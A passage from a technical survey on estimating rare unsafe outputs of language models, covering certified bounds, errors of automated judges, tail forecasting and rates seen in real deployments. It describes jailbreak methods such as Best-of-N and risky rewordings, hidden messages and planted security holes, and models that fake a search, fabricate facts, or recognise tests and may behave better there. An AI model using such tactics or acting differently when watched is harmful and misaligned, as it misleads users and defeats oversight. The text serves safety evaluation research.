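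On the other two tasks, the certified share for every model was at least 42% for email addresses and at least 27% for insecure code. These figures are lower bounds on the behaviour frequency, with a threshold of 10%. They combine a calculation that is certain within each context with statistical inference across contexts, so sampling error comes only from the choice of contexts.

The true share of risky contexts for Qwen3-4B could exceed 22.8%, the upper end of the interval, because some of the 104 open contexts may be risky too. If all of them were, the share in the sample would rise from 18% to 53%. The figures also apply only to this set of contexts, which Wadhwa and colleagues built from jailbreak instructions, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would see toxic text.

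### Why the gap stays wide

On toxicity, the gap between the bounds averaged 0.2 to 0.4 for every model. That is narrow enough to prove that a large risk exists, but proving that p(U|c) is at most one in a million requires labelling outputs that account for all but a millionth of the total probability. Lowering the tolerance narrows the gap only slowly, as the results for Qwen3-4B show.

| Tolerance | Runs per context, insecure code | Average gap | Runs per context, toxicity | Average gap |
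|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 | 82 | 0.268 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 | 561 | 0.224 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 | 4,068 | 0.178 |

Each tenfold reduction in the tolerance requires five to seven times as many runs. For toxicity, increasing the number of runs from 82 to 4,068 narrowed the gap by only a third. At the lowest tolerance, the gap was still 178,000 times too wide to prove that the probability of unsafe output is at most one in a million.

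The program also saves memory by dropping improbable tokens at each step and adding their probability to the upper bound. On toxicity, the dropped probability averaged 0.018 per context. Even if the program labelled everything else, the upper bound therefore couldn't fall to one in a million unless the program dropped far less.

The underlying problem is that a model can say the same harmless thing in many ways. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measure this with the branching factor, *B*, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. There are then about B^N plausible outputs of *N* tokens. They found that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant reduces *B* by a factor of two to five overall, and sometimes from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer.

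Enumerating long outputs is infeasible even with a branching factor of 1.2. If the factor stayed at 1.2 throughout, there would be about 340 effective outputs of 32 tokens, but about 4 × 10³⁹ of 500 tokens. With a branching factor of 2, there would be over four billion effective outputs of just 32 tokens. The effective tree also leaves out the least likely outputs, which a proof that the unsafe probability is below one in a million would have to include.

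Refusals have the same problem. In a smaller experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 500 chains of reasoning from a Qwen3 model and used BEAVER to bound the risk of the answer that followed each one. In 301 cases, the reasoning ended with a decision to refuse a toxic request. BEAVER certified the answer as risky in only nine of these cases and as safe in one. The model could phrase its refusal in so many ways that most phrasings fell below the tolerance and stayed unlabelled.

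Narrower sampling settings make the unsafe probability easier to bound. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, a temperature of 0.7 with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 reduced the average gap from 0.224 to 0.036, and the number of open contexts from 104 to 21. With greedy decoding, 17 runs per context were enough to close the gap. A company that fixes its settings could certify the model at those settings, but the results would not apply if someone downloaded the model and raised the temperature. The main results all use temperature 1 and apply only to that setting.

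Output length is harder to deal with. Sixteen tokens are enough for an email address and 32 for a line or two of code, but working instructions for something dangerous usually take hundreds. The method also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which commercial services rarely provide, so in practice only a model's developers or people using an open model can run it. For open models, Wadhwa and colleagues suggest publishing the certified share of risky contexts with the weights, so anyone adopting the model can recompute it for the contexts they expect to serve.

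## What if the judge of unsafe output is wrong?

Every method so far, from plain sampling to sound bounds, measures the probability that a judge flags an output. If the judge makes mistakes, this can be far from the probability of unsafe output. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), two judges scored the same 12 million outputs from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. One flagged 4.4% of them and the other 0.3%, but only 0.12% were flagged by both. More than half of the outputs the second judge flagged had passed the first, so the judges differed in more than how strict they were.

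### False alarms swamp rare harm

A judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of unsafe outputs that it flags. Its false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags. If a fraction *p* of all outputs is unsafe, the judge flags a fraction

r = s × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose the true risk *p* is 10⁻⁵, the judge's sensitivity *s* is 0.9 and its false-positive rate *f* is 10⁻³. That false-positive rate is realistic for a good filter, since *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic classifiers tuned to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Ten million outputs would include 100 unsafe ones, of which the judge would flag 90. It would also flag about 10,000 safe ones. The observed rate would then be about 0.00101, roughly 100 times the true risk, and under 1% of the flagged outputs would be unsafe. If the developer made the model ten times safer, the observed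 rate would fall by less than 1%.

Even with false positives, the formula implies that *p* is at most r/s, so a tester who knows the sensitivity can still bound the risk from above, though not very tightly. False positives are a bigger problem for lower bounds. If the flagged outputs are all false alarms, proving that their probability is at least 10⁻⁶ doesn't establish any risk of harm, though a person can check for this by reading them.

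### Correcting for the judge's errors

If we know *s* and *f*, we can solve the formula for *p*:

p = (r − f)/(s − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges, and estimates *s* and *f* from a set of outputs that people have also labelled. In the example, the correction gives (0.00100899 − 0.001)/0.899 = 10⁻⁵.

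The correction requires a very accurate estimate of *f*, because a 1% error in *f* is as large as the risk itself. If the true *f* is 0.001, an estimate of 0.00099 makes the corrected risk about double the true risk, and an estimate of 0.00101 makes it negative.

Reducing the standard error of *f* to 10⁻⁵ takes about ten million labelled safe outputs, and the corrected risk would still have a relative error of over 100%. If people instead labelled ten million random outputs, they could estimate the risk without the judge by counting the unsafe ones. They would find about 100, which gives a relative error of 10%.

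Correcting an observed rate for the judge's errors can give a negative estimate, and a common fix is to replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, does this whenever the observed rate is below its classifier's false-positive rate of 3.2%. In a safety test, the same rule could lead to a report of no risk when unsafe output is only too rare for the judge to measure. The correction also fails when a judge misses every defect, because no formula can recover the true number from an observed rate of zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested agents that carry out transactions, the judge flagged nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

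Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, suggests checking Youden's J, which is *s* − *f*, before trusting a correction. The correction divides by J, so a low value is a good warning. But when harm is rare, the correction can be unreliable even if J is high, as in the example, where J is 0.899 and a perfect score is 1.

When two models are compared, a judge may make more mistakes on one model's outputs than on the other's. Fiedler tested this with answers to biology questions and found that J for one judge was 0.09 on one model and 0.38 on the other. A comparison corrected with the same error rates for both models favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

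When harm is rare, having people read the flagged outputs is more efficient. In the example, they would read about 10,090 outputs instead of ten million and confirm the 90 unsafe ones. The ten that the judge missed are much harder to find, because only about one in a million unflagged outputs is unsafe. If people read 1,000 unflagged outputs and found none unsafe, the rule of three would still give an upper bound of 0.3% on the unsafe share of unflagged outputs, 300 times the true risk. A tester can instead measure the judge's sensitivity on known unsafe outputs, but these may not resemble the ones the model produces.

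### How accurate are current judges?

The table gives results from three papers that compare judges with human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tests six judges, including JADES, which breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, and JailbreakBench, which asks for one overall verdict. *ProbGuard* compares its own judge, CalibEval, with general-purpose models. *SARSteer* (2025) checks a judge of models that take audio input.

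| Judge | Outputs tested | Unsafe outputs flagged | Safe outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 330 ambiguous answers to jailbreaks | 92% | 3.9% |
| JailbreakBench | The same | 75% | 12% |
| CalibEval | 1,000 answers from a public dataset | 94.4% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | The same | 99.6% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The same | 99.4% | 39.2% |
| *SARSteer*'s judge | 500 answers from audio models | 98.4% | 13.7% |

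Some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as unsafe. GPT-5 may apply a stricter standard than the people who labelled the dataset. Judges also do better on some subjects than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that they are better at recognising explicit harm, such as violence, than at recognising bad advice in regulated fields such as finance.

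The false-positive rates of 4% to 41% come from tests with many difficult cases. Rates that high would make rare harm impossible to measure, but most outputs of a well-trained model are plain refusals, which are easy to judge. In the 10,000-sample experiment by Angell and colleagues, the judge flagged none of Olmo-3-7B's roughly 2.6 million outputs for 257 of the requests. The false-positive rate depends heavily on which safe outputs are being judged, so a rate from one benchmark can't be used in the correction for another model or context.

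The outputs that this judge did flag are more doubtful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 outputs, mostly responses to jailbreaks, that the same judge had flagged at an equivalent cut-off. They rated only 22% harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.) The 22% may not apply to Angell and colleagues' requests, which used no jailbreaks. But if the judge wrongly flagged one safe output in 7,400, that could account for all of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%.

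*A Coin Flip for Safety* also ran four other judges on a balanced selection of these outputs and found they did little better than chance. A second judge of this kind is therefore a poor way to check the outputs the first one flags as unsafe. The four judges may be more accurate in general, because the selection left out everything the first judge had passed, including nearly all the easy refusals.

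Attacks that try many times benefit most when the judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a request, samples up to 10,000 answers, and counts as successful if the judge flags any of them. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged outputs that were actually harmful.

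### Moving the threshold and adding judges

Many judges give a score, and the tester chooses the threshold above which an output counts as unsafe. When harm is rare, a strict threshold can be worth using even if it greatly reduces sensitivity. Suppose that, in the example, it lowers the false-positive rate *f* from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ and the sensitivity *s* from 0.9 to 0.3. The observed rate is then 4 × 10⁻⁶, and three-quarters of the flagged outputs are unsafe.

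Real judges may not offer such a good trade-off. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports results from one run of a detector for malicious instructions, using two conventions for which decisions count as a detection. Under the first, the detector caught 94.77% of attacks and flagged 11.70% of harmless items. Under the second, it caught 0.80% of attacks and flagged 1.51% of harmless items, so it was more likely to flag a harmless item than an attack. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that *s* is larger than *f*, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out, so it doesn't work under the second convention.

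No score threshold can reliably separate harmful outputs from harmless ones if both get similar scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a judge scores a random harmful output above a random harmless one. Random scoring would give 0.5. For a judge called JailJudge, the AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attacks on Llama-3.1-8B.

Judges share many mistakes, which limits the benefit of requiring two of them to agree. If their errors were independent, two judges with *f* = 10⁻³ would both flag only one safe output in a million. But on some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. Combining different kinds of judge may work better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that a classifier reading a model's internal activations and one reading its text made more independent errors than two text classifiers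 did.

### Importance sampling makes some mistakes expensive

In the earlier importance sampling example, with a true risk of 10⁻⁴, about 100 of the 500 draws were unsafe, and each had a tiny weight. The safe outputs had an average weight of 1.25, which didn't affect the estimate because they counted as zero.

If the judge wrongly flags one safe output of average weight, the estimate rises by 1.25/500 = 0.0025 and becomes 26 times too high. With *f* = 10⁻³, this would happen at least once in about a third of tests. In the other two-thirds, the estimate would look fine. Correcting the error takes little work, because a person can read all 100 or so flagged outputs, starting with the ones with the largest weights.

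The smallest published estimates are especially sensitive to errors by the judge. Angell and colleagues estimated a probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, using 1,000 draws. If their judge wrongly flagged one in a million of the model's ordinary refusals, the probability of flagged output would be 200,000 times that figure, and the 1,000 draws would almost certainly not have revealed the error.

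A judge can also make new kinds of errors on an altered model's outputs, for example when they agree enthusiastically to help and then give useless instructions. The weights account for how rarely the original model would write such text, so these errors shouldn't bias the observed rate in the long run. But the judge's error rates may differ between the two models' outputs, so a tester can't measure them on one model and apply them to the other. The method for choosing a proposal also relies on the judge, so one false alarm with a large weight could steer it towards a proposal that produces many false alarms.

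### Judge errors in image generators

Xu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to images. They tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on 48 sensitive concepts, such as identities, copyrighted material and unsafe content. They generated 50 images for each concept in each setting. The judge was CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, with a separate threshold for each concept.

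The judge detected the concept much more often when people used learned embeddings, which are lists of numbers trained to stand for a concept, than when they used ordinary text prompts. For the oldest version, it detected the concept in 58% of images made with embeddings and 32% of those made with text prompts. For the newest version, the rates were 44% with embeddings and 20% with text prompts.

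They also bound how much risk can change when the distribution of images changes from P to Q, for instance after an update:

|risk under P − risk under Q| ≤ TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of images. The bound is true almost by definition because the flagged images are one such set. It is very loose for rare events. With a distance of 0.01, the risk could rise from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

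A second bound adds two terms. One grows with the average distance between images under P and Q and with how quickly the judge's score changes from one image to another. The other is the share of images close to the threshold, where a small change can reverse the verdict. This explains why borderline images make risk estimates unstable, but Xu and colleagues don't calculate either term for the generators they tested.

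Xu and colleagues' treatment of judge errors is more useful. If the judge's detection rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f* are the same in two settings, the observed difference in risk is the true difference multiplied by *s* − *f*. The false alarms cancel, so the riskier setting still looks riskier as long as *s* is larger than *f*. If the error rates differ, the comparison is reliable only when the true difference is larger than the difference between the judge's biases. A gap of 26 percentage points, as between prompts and embeddings, would probably be large enough, but a gap of one in 100,000 could easily be an artefact. They warn that they haven't shown CLIP's error rates to be constant.

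They also used human labels to turn CLIP's scores into probabilities. This lowered the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the 0-or-1 label, in all six groups of images they checked. They prove that the error in the average predicted risk is at most the square root of this score. In their best group the Brier score was 0.132, which guarantees only that the average predicted risk is within about 0.36 of the rate given by the human labels.

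### Predicting risk from the first few tokens

*ProbGuard*, the monitor that stops dangerous outputs early, makes its prediction after about ten tokens. It reads the user's request and the probabilities of the model's 50 most likely tokens at each step. If the model wrote "Sorry" but gave "Sure" a probability of 0.3, the monitor receives that probability, whereas a filter that reads only the text doesn't. *ProbGuard* doesn't need the model's internal activations, so the same monitor can work with different models.

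The training target for each partial answer was the share of its 16 sampled continuations that CalibEval labelled unsafe. The partial answers came from 3,000 harmful requests. Using 16 continuations instead of 128 changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict for 3.6% of partial answers, which seems acceptable for a filter.

The monitor then made predictions for three models on three datasets. It had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations, at 0.004 to 0.069. It also had the lowest expected calibration error in eight of them, at 0.007 to 0.054. This error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk once the predictions are sorted into ten bins. Most of the 13 competing methods had much larger errors, but they weren't trained to predict these targets, and many were designed to give a yes-or-no verdict on a finished answer.

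*ProbGuard* also reduced the average success rate of six jailbreak attacks on Qwen3-8B, from 54% to 0.8% on one set of requests and from 38% to 0.7% on another. These tests used only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often the monitor would cut off a harmless answer.

Despite these results, it is not suited to measuring rare risks. With 16 continuations, the smallest target above zero is 6.25%, and a partial answer with a true risk of one in a thousand gets a target of zero 98% of the time. Averaging over many similar cases could in principle recover smaller risks, but the judge's errors would bias the average. If CalibEval's false-positive rate of 5.8% applied to these continuations, a perfectly safe partial answer would have an average target of 5.8%.

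### Harm that no single output contains

Even a perfect judge can assess only what the definition of U includes. A fraudster could ask for a thousand harmless, friendly emails and use them to win the trust of a thousand victims. Each email would have zero probability of being unsafe. We could treat the whole series as one output, but then the risk would depend on what the fraudster asks next. Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user to extend their method to longer conversations, but the accuracy of the estimate would then depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

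Harm can also depend on facts about the user that aren't in the context. A homeowner and a burglar might send the same question about opening a lock. The model's output distribution and p(U|c) are the same for both, although the answer is useful to the homeowner and dangerous when given to the burglar. Someone has to decide whether to count the answer as unsafe for everyone or to estimate how many of the people who ask are burglars.

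Inspection cannot detect some dangerous content. A program could contain a deliberate security hole that looks like an ordinary mistake, or a text could carry a secret message in its choice of words. The judge's sensitivity to such content may be close to zero, and comparing its verdicts with human labels won't reveal this, because people miss the same content. Consensus sampling, which combines several models, is one attempt to limit this risk.

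## How does risk per query become risk over a whole deployment?

If each use of a model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe output, a million independent uses will produce one unsafe output on average, but the chance of at least one is about 63%. A test of a million such outputs has the same chance of including an unsafe one.

If many developers were in this position, about 37% would see no unsafe output, 37% would see one, 18% two and 8% three or more, for an average of one each.

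The chance of a harmful output on a given day is easy to confuse with the expected number of harmful outputs. In a footnote with the same figures, Angell and colleagues approximate the chance by the expected number, which is 1. This approximation is good only when the expected number is well below 1.

| Expected number of unsafe outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
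| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

For large deployments, the chance of at least one unsafe output soon stops being informative, because it is practically 100% whether the developer should expect ten unsafe outputs or ten thousand.

### When uses depend on each other

Dependence between uses can greatly affect the chance of at least one failure, but it doesn't affect the expected number of failures, because expected values add whether or not the uses are independent.

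Suppose a company sends all its million uses through one system prompt. With one system prompt in a thousand, the model's probability of unsafe output is 0.001 per use, and with the rest it is practically zero. Before the company picks its prompt, the average risk per use is one in a million and the expected number of failures is one, as before. But the chance of any failure is only about 0.1%, because the company will almost certainly pick a harmless prompt. If it picks a bad one, it will get about 1,000 unsafe outputs. If each use had its own randomly chosen system prompt, the chance of any failure would go back to 63%.

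Uncertainty about the risk has the same effect, since the same unknown probability applies to every use. The earlier tester, who thinks the unsafe probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, expects about five failures over a million uses. If the probability were known to be five in a million, the chance of at least one failure would be 99%. For this tester it is about 50%, because there will probably be either around ten failures or none.

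Repeated attempts matter in a different way. Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same harmful request, which it answers with probability 0.001. If each person tries once, about one of them will get the answer. If each keeps trying until they succeed or have made 1,000 attempts, about 632 will get it. The share of unsafe outputs is the same in both cases, one in a thousand, so a developer who tracks only that rate won't notice the difference. (This assumes that each attempt starts a new conversation. Within one conversation, an earlier refusal becomes part of the context and may raise or lower the risk.)

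### One wording is a poor guide to the others

People rarely phrase a request in the exact words a tester used. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, reword 309 of their 313 harmful requests in 25 ways each. It refused to reword the other four, which concerned biosecurity. The rewordings were ordinary paraphrases, not attempts to trick the model being tested. The researchers then used importance sampling to estimate the probability of unsafe output for each wording. Rewording a request often changed that probability by several orders of magnitude. The table gives the results for two requests.

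| Request | Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to spread xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |
| How to make someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |

For Phi-4, the riskiest wording of the first question was "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?", with a risk of 0.19. If users chose at random among the 26 wordings, this one alone would make the average risk at least 0.19/26, or about 0.007. A tester who measured only the original wording would underestimate that average by a factor of nearly 8,000.

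These comparisons exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high. Some rewordings also changed the request. In one original, the user wanted to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and the rewording left out the trick. But plain sampling confirmed that the effect is large. With 100 outputs per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful output for 11% of the original requests and for 61% of their riskiest rewordings. The corresponding figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

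A tester therefore needs to measure many contexts, and can then use them to predict the risk in new ones. Let F(τ) be the share of contexts whose unsafe probability is at most τ. If *n* new contexts come independently from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of them exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 2 in 1,000 contexts exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new contexts exceeds it is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

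Angell and colleagues tested this formula by randomly assigning 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and 70% to a simulated deployment. The predictions were close at several thresholds, but the test was easy because nearly every rewording in the deployment had another version of the same request in the evaluation set. Each request had 25 rewordings, so the chance that none of them landed in the evaluation set was about 1 in 7,500. The formula also can't estimate the chance of risks higher than any in the evaluation set. If no tested context exceeds τ, the estimate of F(τ) is 1, and the predicted chance of exceeding τ is zero however large the deployment is.

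### Extrapolating from the ten riskiest contexts

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to forecast risks higher than any they measured. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. According to a central theorem, if the maximum of a sample, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the sample grows, that distribution must be one of three types. One is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially.

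They first convert each context's unsafe probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

They then assume that the scores have a Gumbel tail. If S(ψ) is the share of contexts that score above ψ, this means that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate *p* in each of *m* test contexts and convert it to a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. About *i* in *m* contexts score at least as high as the *i*-th of them, which gives an estimate of S at each.
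3. Fit a straight line through these ten points by least squares.
4. For a deployment of *n* contexts, find the score at which S is 1/*n*, which is −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability. (The paper has the wrong sign in front of *b*.)

As a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose the riskiest 1% of contexts have an unsafe probability of at least 0.01, and the riskiest 0.1% have one of at least 0.03. The first two rows of the table give these measurements, and the other rows extend the line through these two points.

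| Share of contexts | −log p | Score | Unsafe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.51 | −1.25 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.67 | −0.98 | 0.07 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.03 | −0.71 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.55 | −0.44 | 0.21 |

Each row adds about 0.27 to the score, which is the same as multiplying −log p by 0.76. Because the score uses a double logarithm, it can rise without limit while the probability stays below 1. Tripling the probability in each row instead would give a probability of 2.43 at one context in ten million, which is impossible.

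The same line can be used to forecast three measures. The worst-context risk among 100,000 contexts is about 0.13. The behaviour frequency for a threshold of 0.5 is about one in a billion, because the line reaches 0.5 at that point. To forecast aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, using the measured probabilities for common contexts and the line for rarer ones.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a straight line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, point out that the tail of a normal distribution is curved, even though its maxima approach the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues support their assumption mainly by analogy with training, where a language model's average error on new text falls along a fairly straight line as computation increases, if both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Searching more contexts for the riskiest one is also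 a kind of optimisation, so they expect it to follow a similar pattern. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but only experiments can show how far it holds.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

In the main experiment, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. Jones and colleagues tested two Claude models and their base models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the actual results.

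For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p. In the table, an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-context risk, average error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-context risk, share of underestimates | 34% | 72% |
| Behaviour frequency, average error | 0.8 | 3.7 |
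| Aggregate risk from 1,000 queries, average error | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method was clearly better, although the log-normal fit is a weak baseline because ordinary queries largely determine its tail. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. The worst-context forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average (on a log scale). More test queries reduced the average error, which for deployments of 10,000 queries fell from 2.2 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

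For each topic in the main experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote one sentence that gave away a key fact and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly that sentence. This saved computation because it takes only one run of the model per query, but it doesn't measure the probability of a harmful answer, since the model could reveal the same fact in many other ways. Forecasts that work for one sentence might not work for all harmful answers together.

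They checked this in a smaller experiment by sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looking for a keyword. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average (0.17 on a log10 scale). When no tested query had a risk above 0.5 but one in the simulated deployment did, the forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of cases. This is encouraging, but many of these probabilities were large, which limits the possible error. A forecast of 0.3, for example, can be too low by at most a factor of about three. The keyword may also appear in a refusal, so finding it doesn't always mean the answer was unsafe.

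In another experiment, the model received 100,000 different system prompts, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant, followed by multiple-choice questions. Some of the options involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's average error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The method therefore isn't limited to harmful requests, though a multiple-choice answer may be weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

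### How far can the line go?

The ten highest scores always span only about a factor of ten in rarity. With 1,000 test queries, they cover contexts from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A small measurement error can therefore change the forecast considerably. In the two-point example, if the value for the riskiest 0.1% of contexts were 0.02 or 0.04 instead of 0.03, the forecast at one context in 100,000 would be 0.06 or 0.21 instead of 0.13. At one in a billion, it would be 0.23 or 0.69.

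Jones and colleagues checked deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than their tests. They argue that reaching real deployment sizes would take only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, and over that range, curvature in the trend that was too slight to notice over two or three could matter a great deal.

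A rare kind of context can also make the forecast far too low. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that produces unsafe output 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including the trick, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86% chance. The other queries could still fit a straight line perfectly, and that line could forecast a worst-context risk of 0.13.

The method also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in how people use a model, or attackers who adapt to its responses. An attacker who keeps the most promising request and improves it can reach risky contexts much faster than random sampling. The forecast is reasonable evidence of the risk from a fixed group of users, but not an upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

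Schwarzer and Niekum later tested the method on real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models they tested, forecasts from 44 prompts were too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the actual maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

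This is a harsh test, because 44 prompts are fewer than Jones and colleagues ever used and the factors come from the worst deployment size for each model. But larger samples didn't make the errors consistent. In a separate analysis with one of the models, each forecast was for a deployment ten times larger than the test. Forecasts of almost the same risk were too low on average with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. So a tester can't fix the method by always raising its forecasts by the same factor.

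Schwarzer and Niekum explain why forecasts can be too high or too low. The usual way of assigning rarities to the ten highest scores makes forecasts too high on average, even if the tail is straight. A curved tail can push them in either direction, and they come out too low if the test is missing a kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two distributions of scores can be almost identical overall but differ enormously in the far tail, so a forecast can be wrong even when the test prompts look like ordinary use.

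They propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, their first version made the models answer even ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept the model working and reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model could learn to lower the measured score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its response.

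### Failure rates in real traffic

A failure rate applies only to the contexts it was estimated from. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built artificial prompts by turning random numbers into tokens and estimated how often these prompts led to extremely long or repetitive responses. The estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they say their figures are not rates for real deployments.

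OpenAI has published rates of misbehaviour in real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They also tested whether they could have predicted each new model's rates. They took conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response. An automated judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these responses, and later in real conversations with the new model.

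For GPT-5.4, they used about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks in March 2026. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 responses. "Calculator hacking" means the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched for information.

| Type of misbehaviour | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 |
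| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Most of these predictions were within a factor of three, but the one for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how the model's tools behaved. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the service perfectly.

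On average, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. They were more useful for anticipating the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the simulation predicted the right direction 84% of the time when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Even at the lowest measured rate in the table, 3.7 per 100,000, a billion responses would include about 37,000 that the judge flags for unsafe help with self-harm. All of them could in principle be false alarms, since a judge with a false-positive rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would flag about that many even if every response were safe.

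Williams and colleagues' figures also leave out much of what people do with OpenAI's models: they exclude business accounts, access through other companies' software, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data. Among the users they include, rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. A single rate for a deployment is therefore an average over changing conditions.

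Real conversations have another advantage over ordinary safety tests, which models can often recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate on the test will be lower than in real use, however many samples the tester draws. In the simulated deployment, the model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as in real use.

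Outside researchers usually have no access to such conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat for each model. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for outsiders to roughly check how often common failures occur, at least in OpenAI's models. The method may work less well for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with older versions of ChatGPT.

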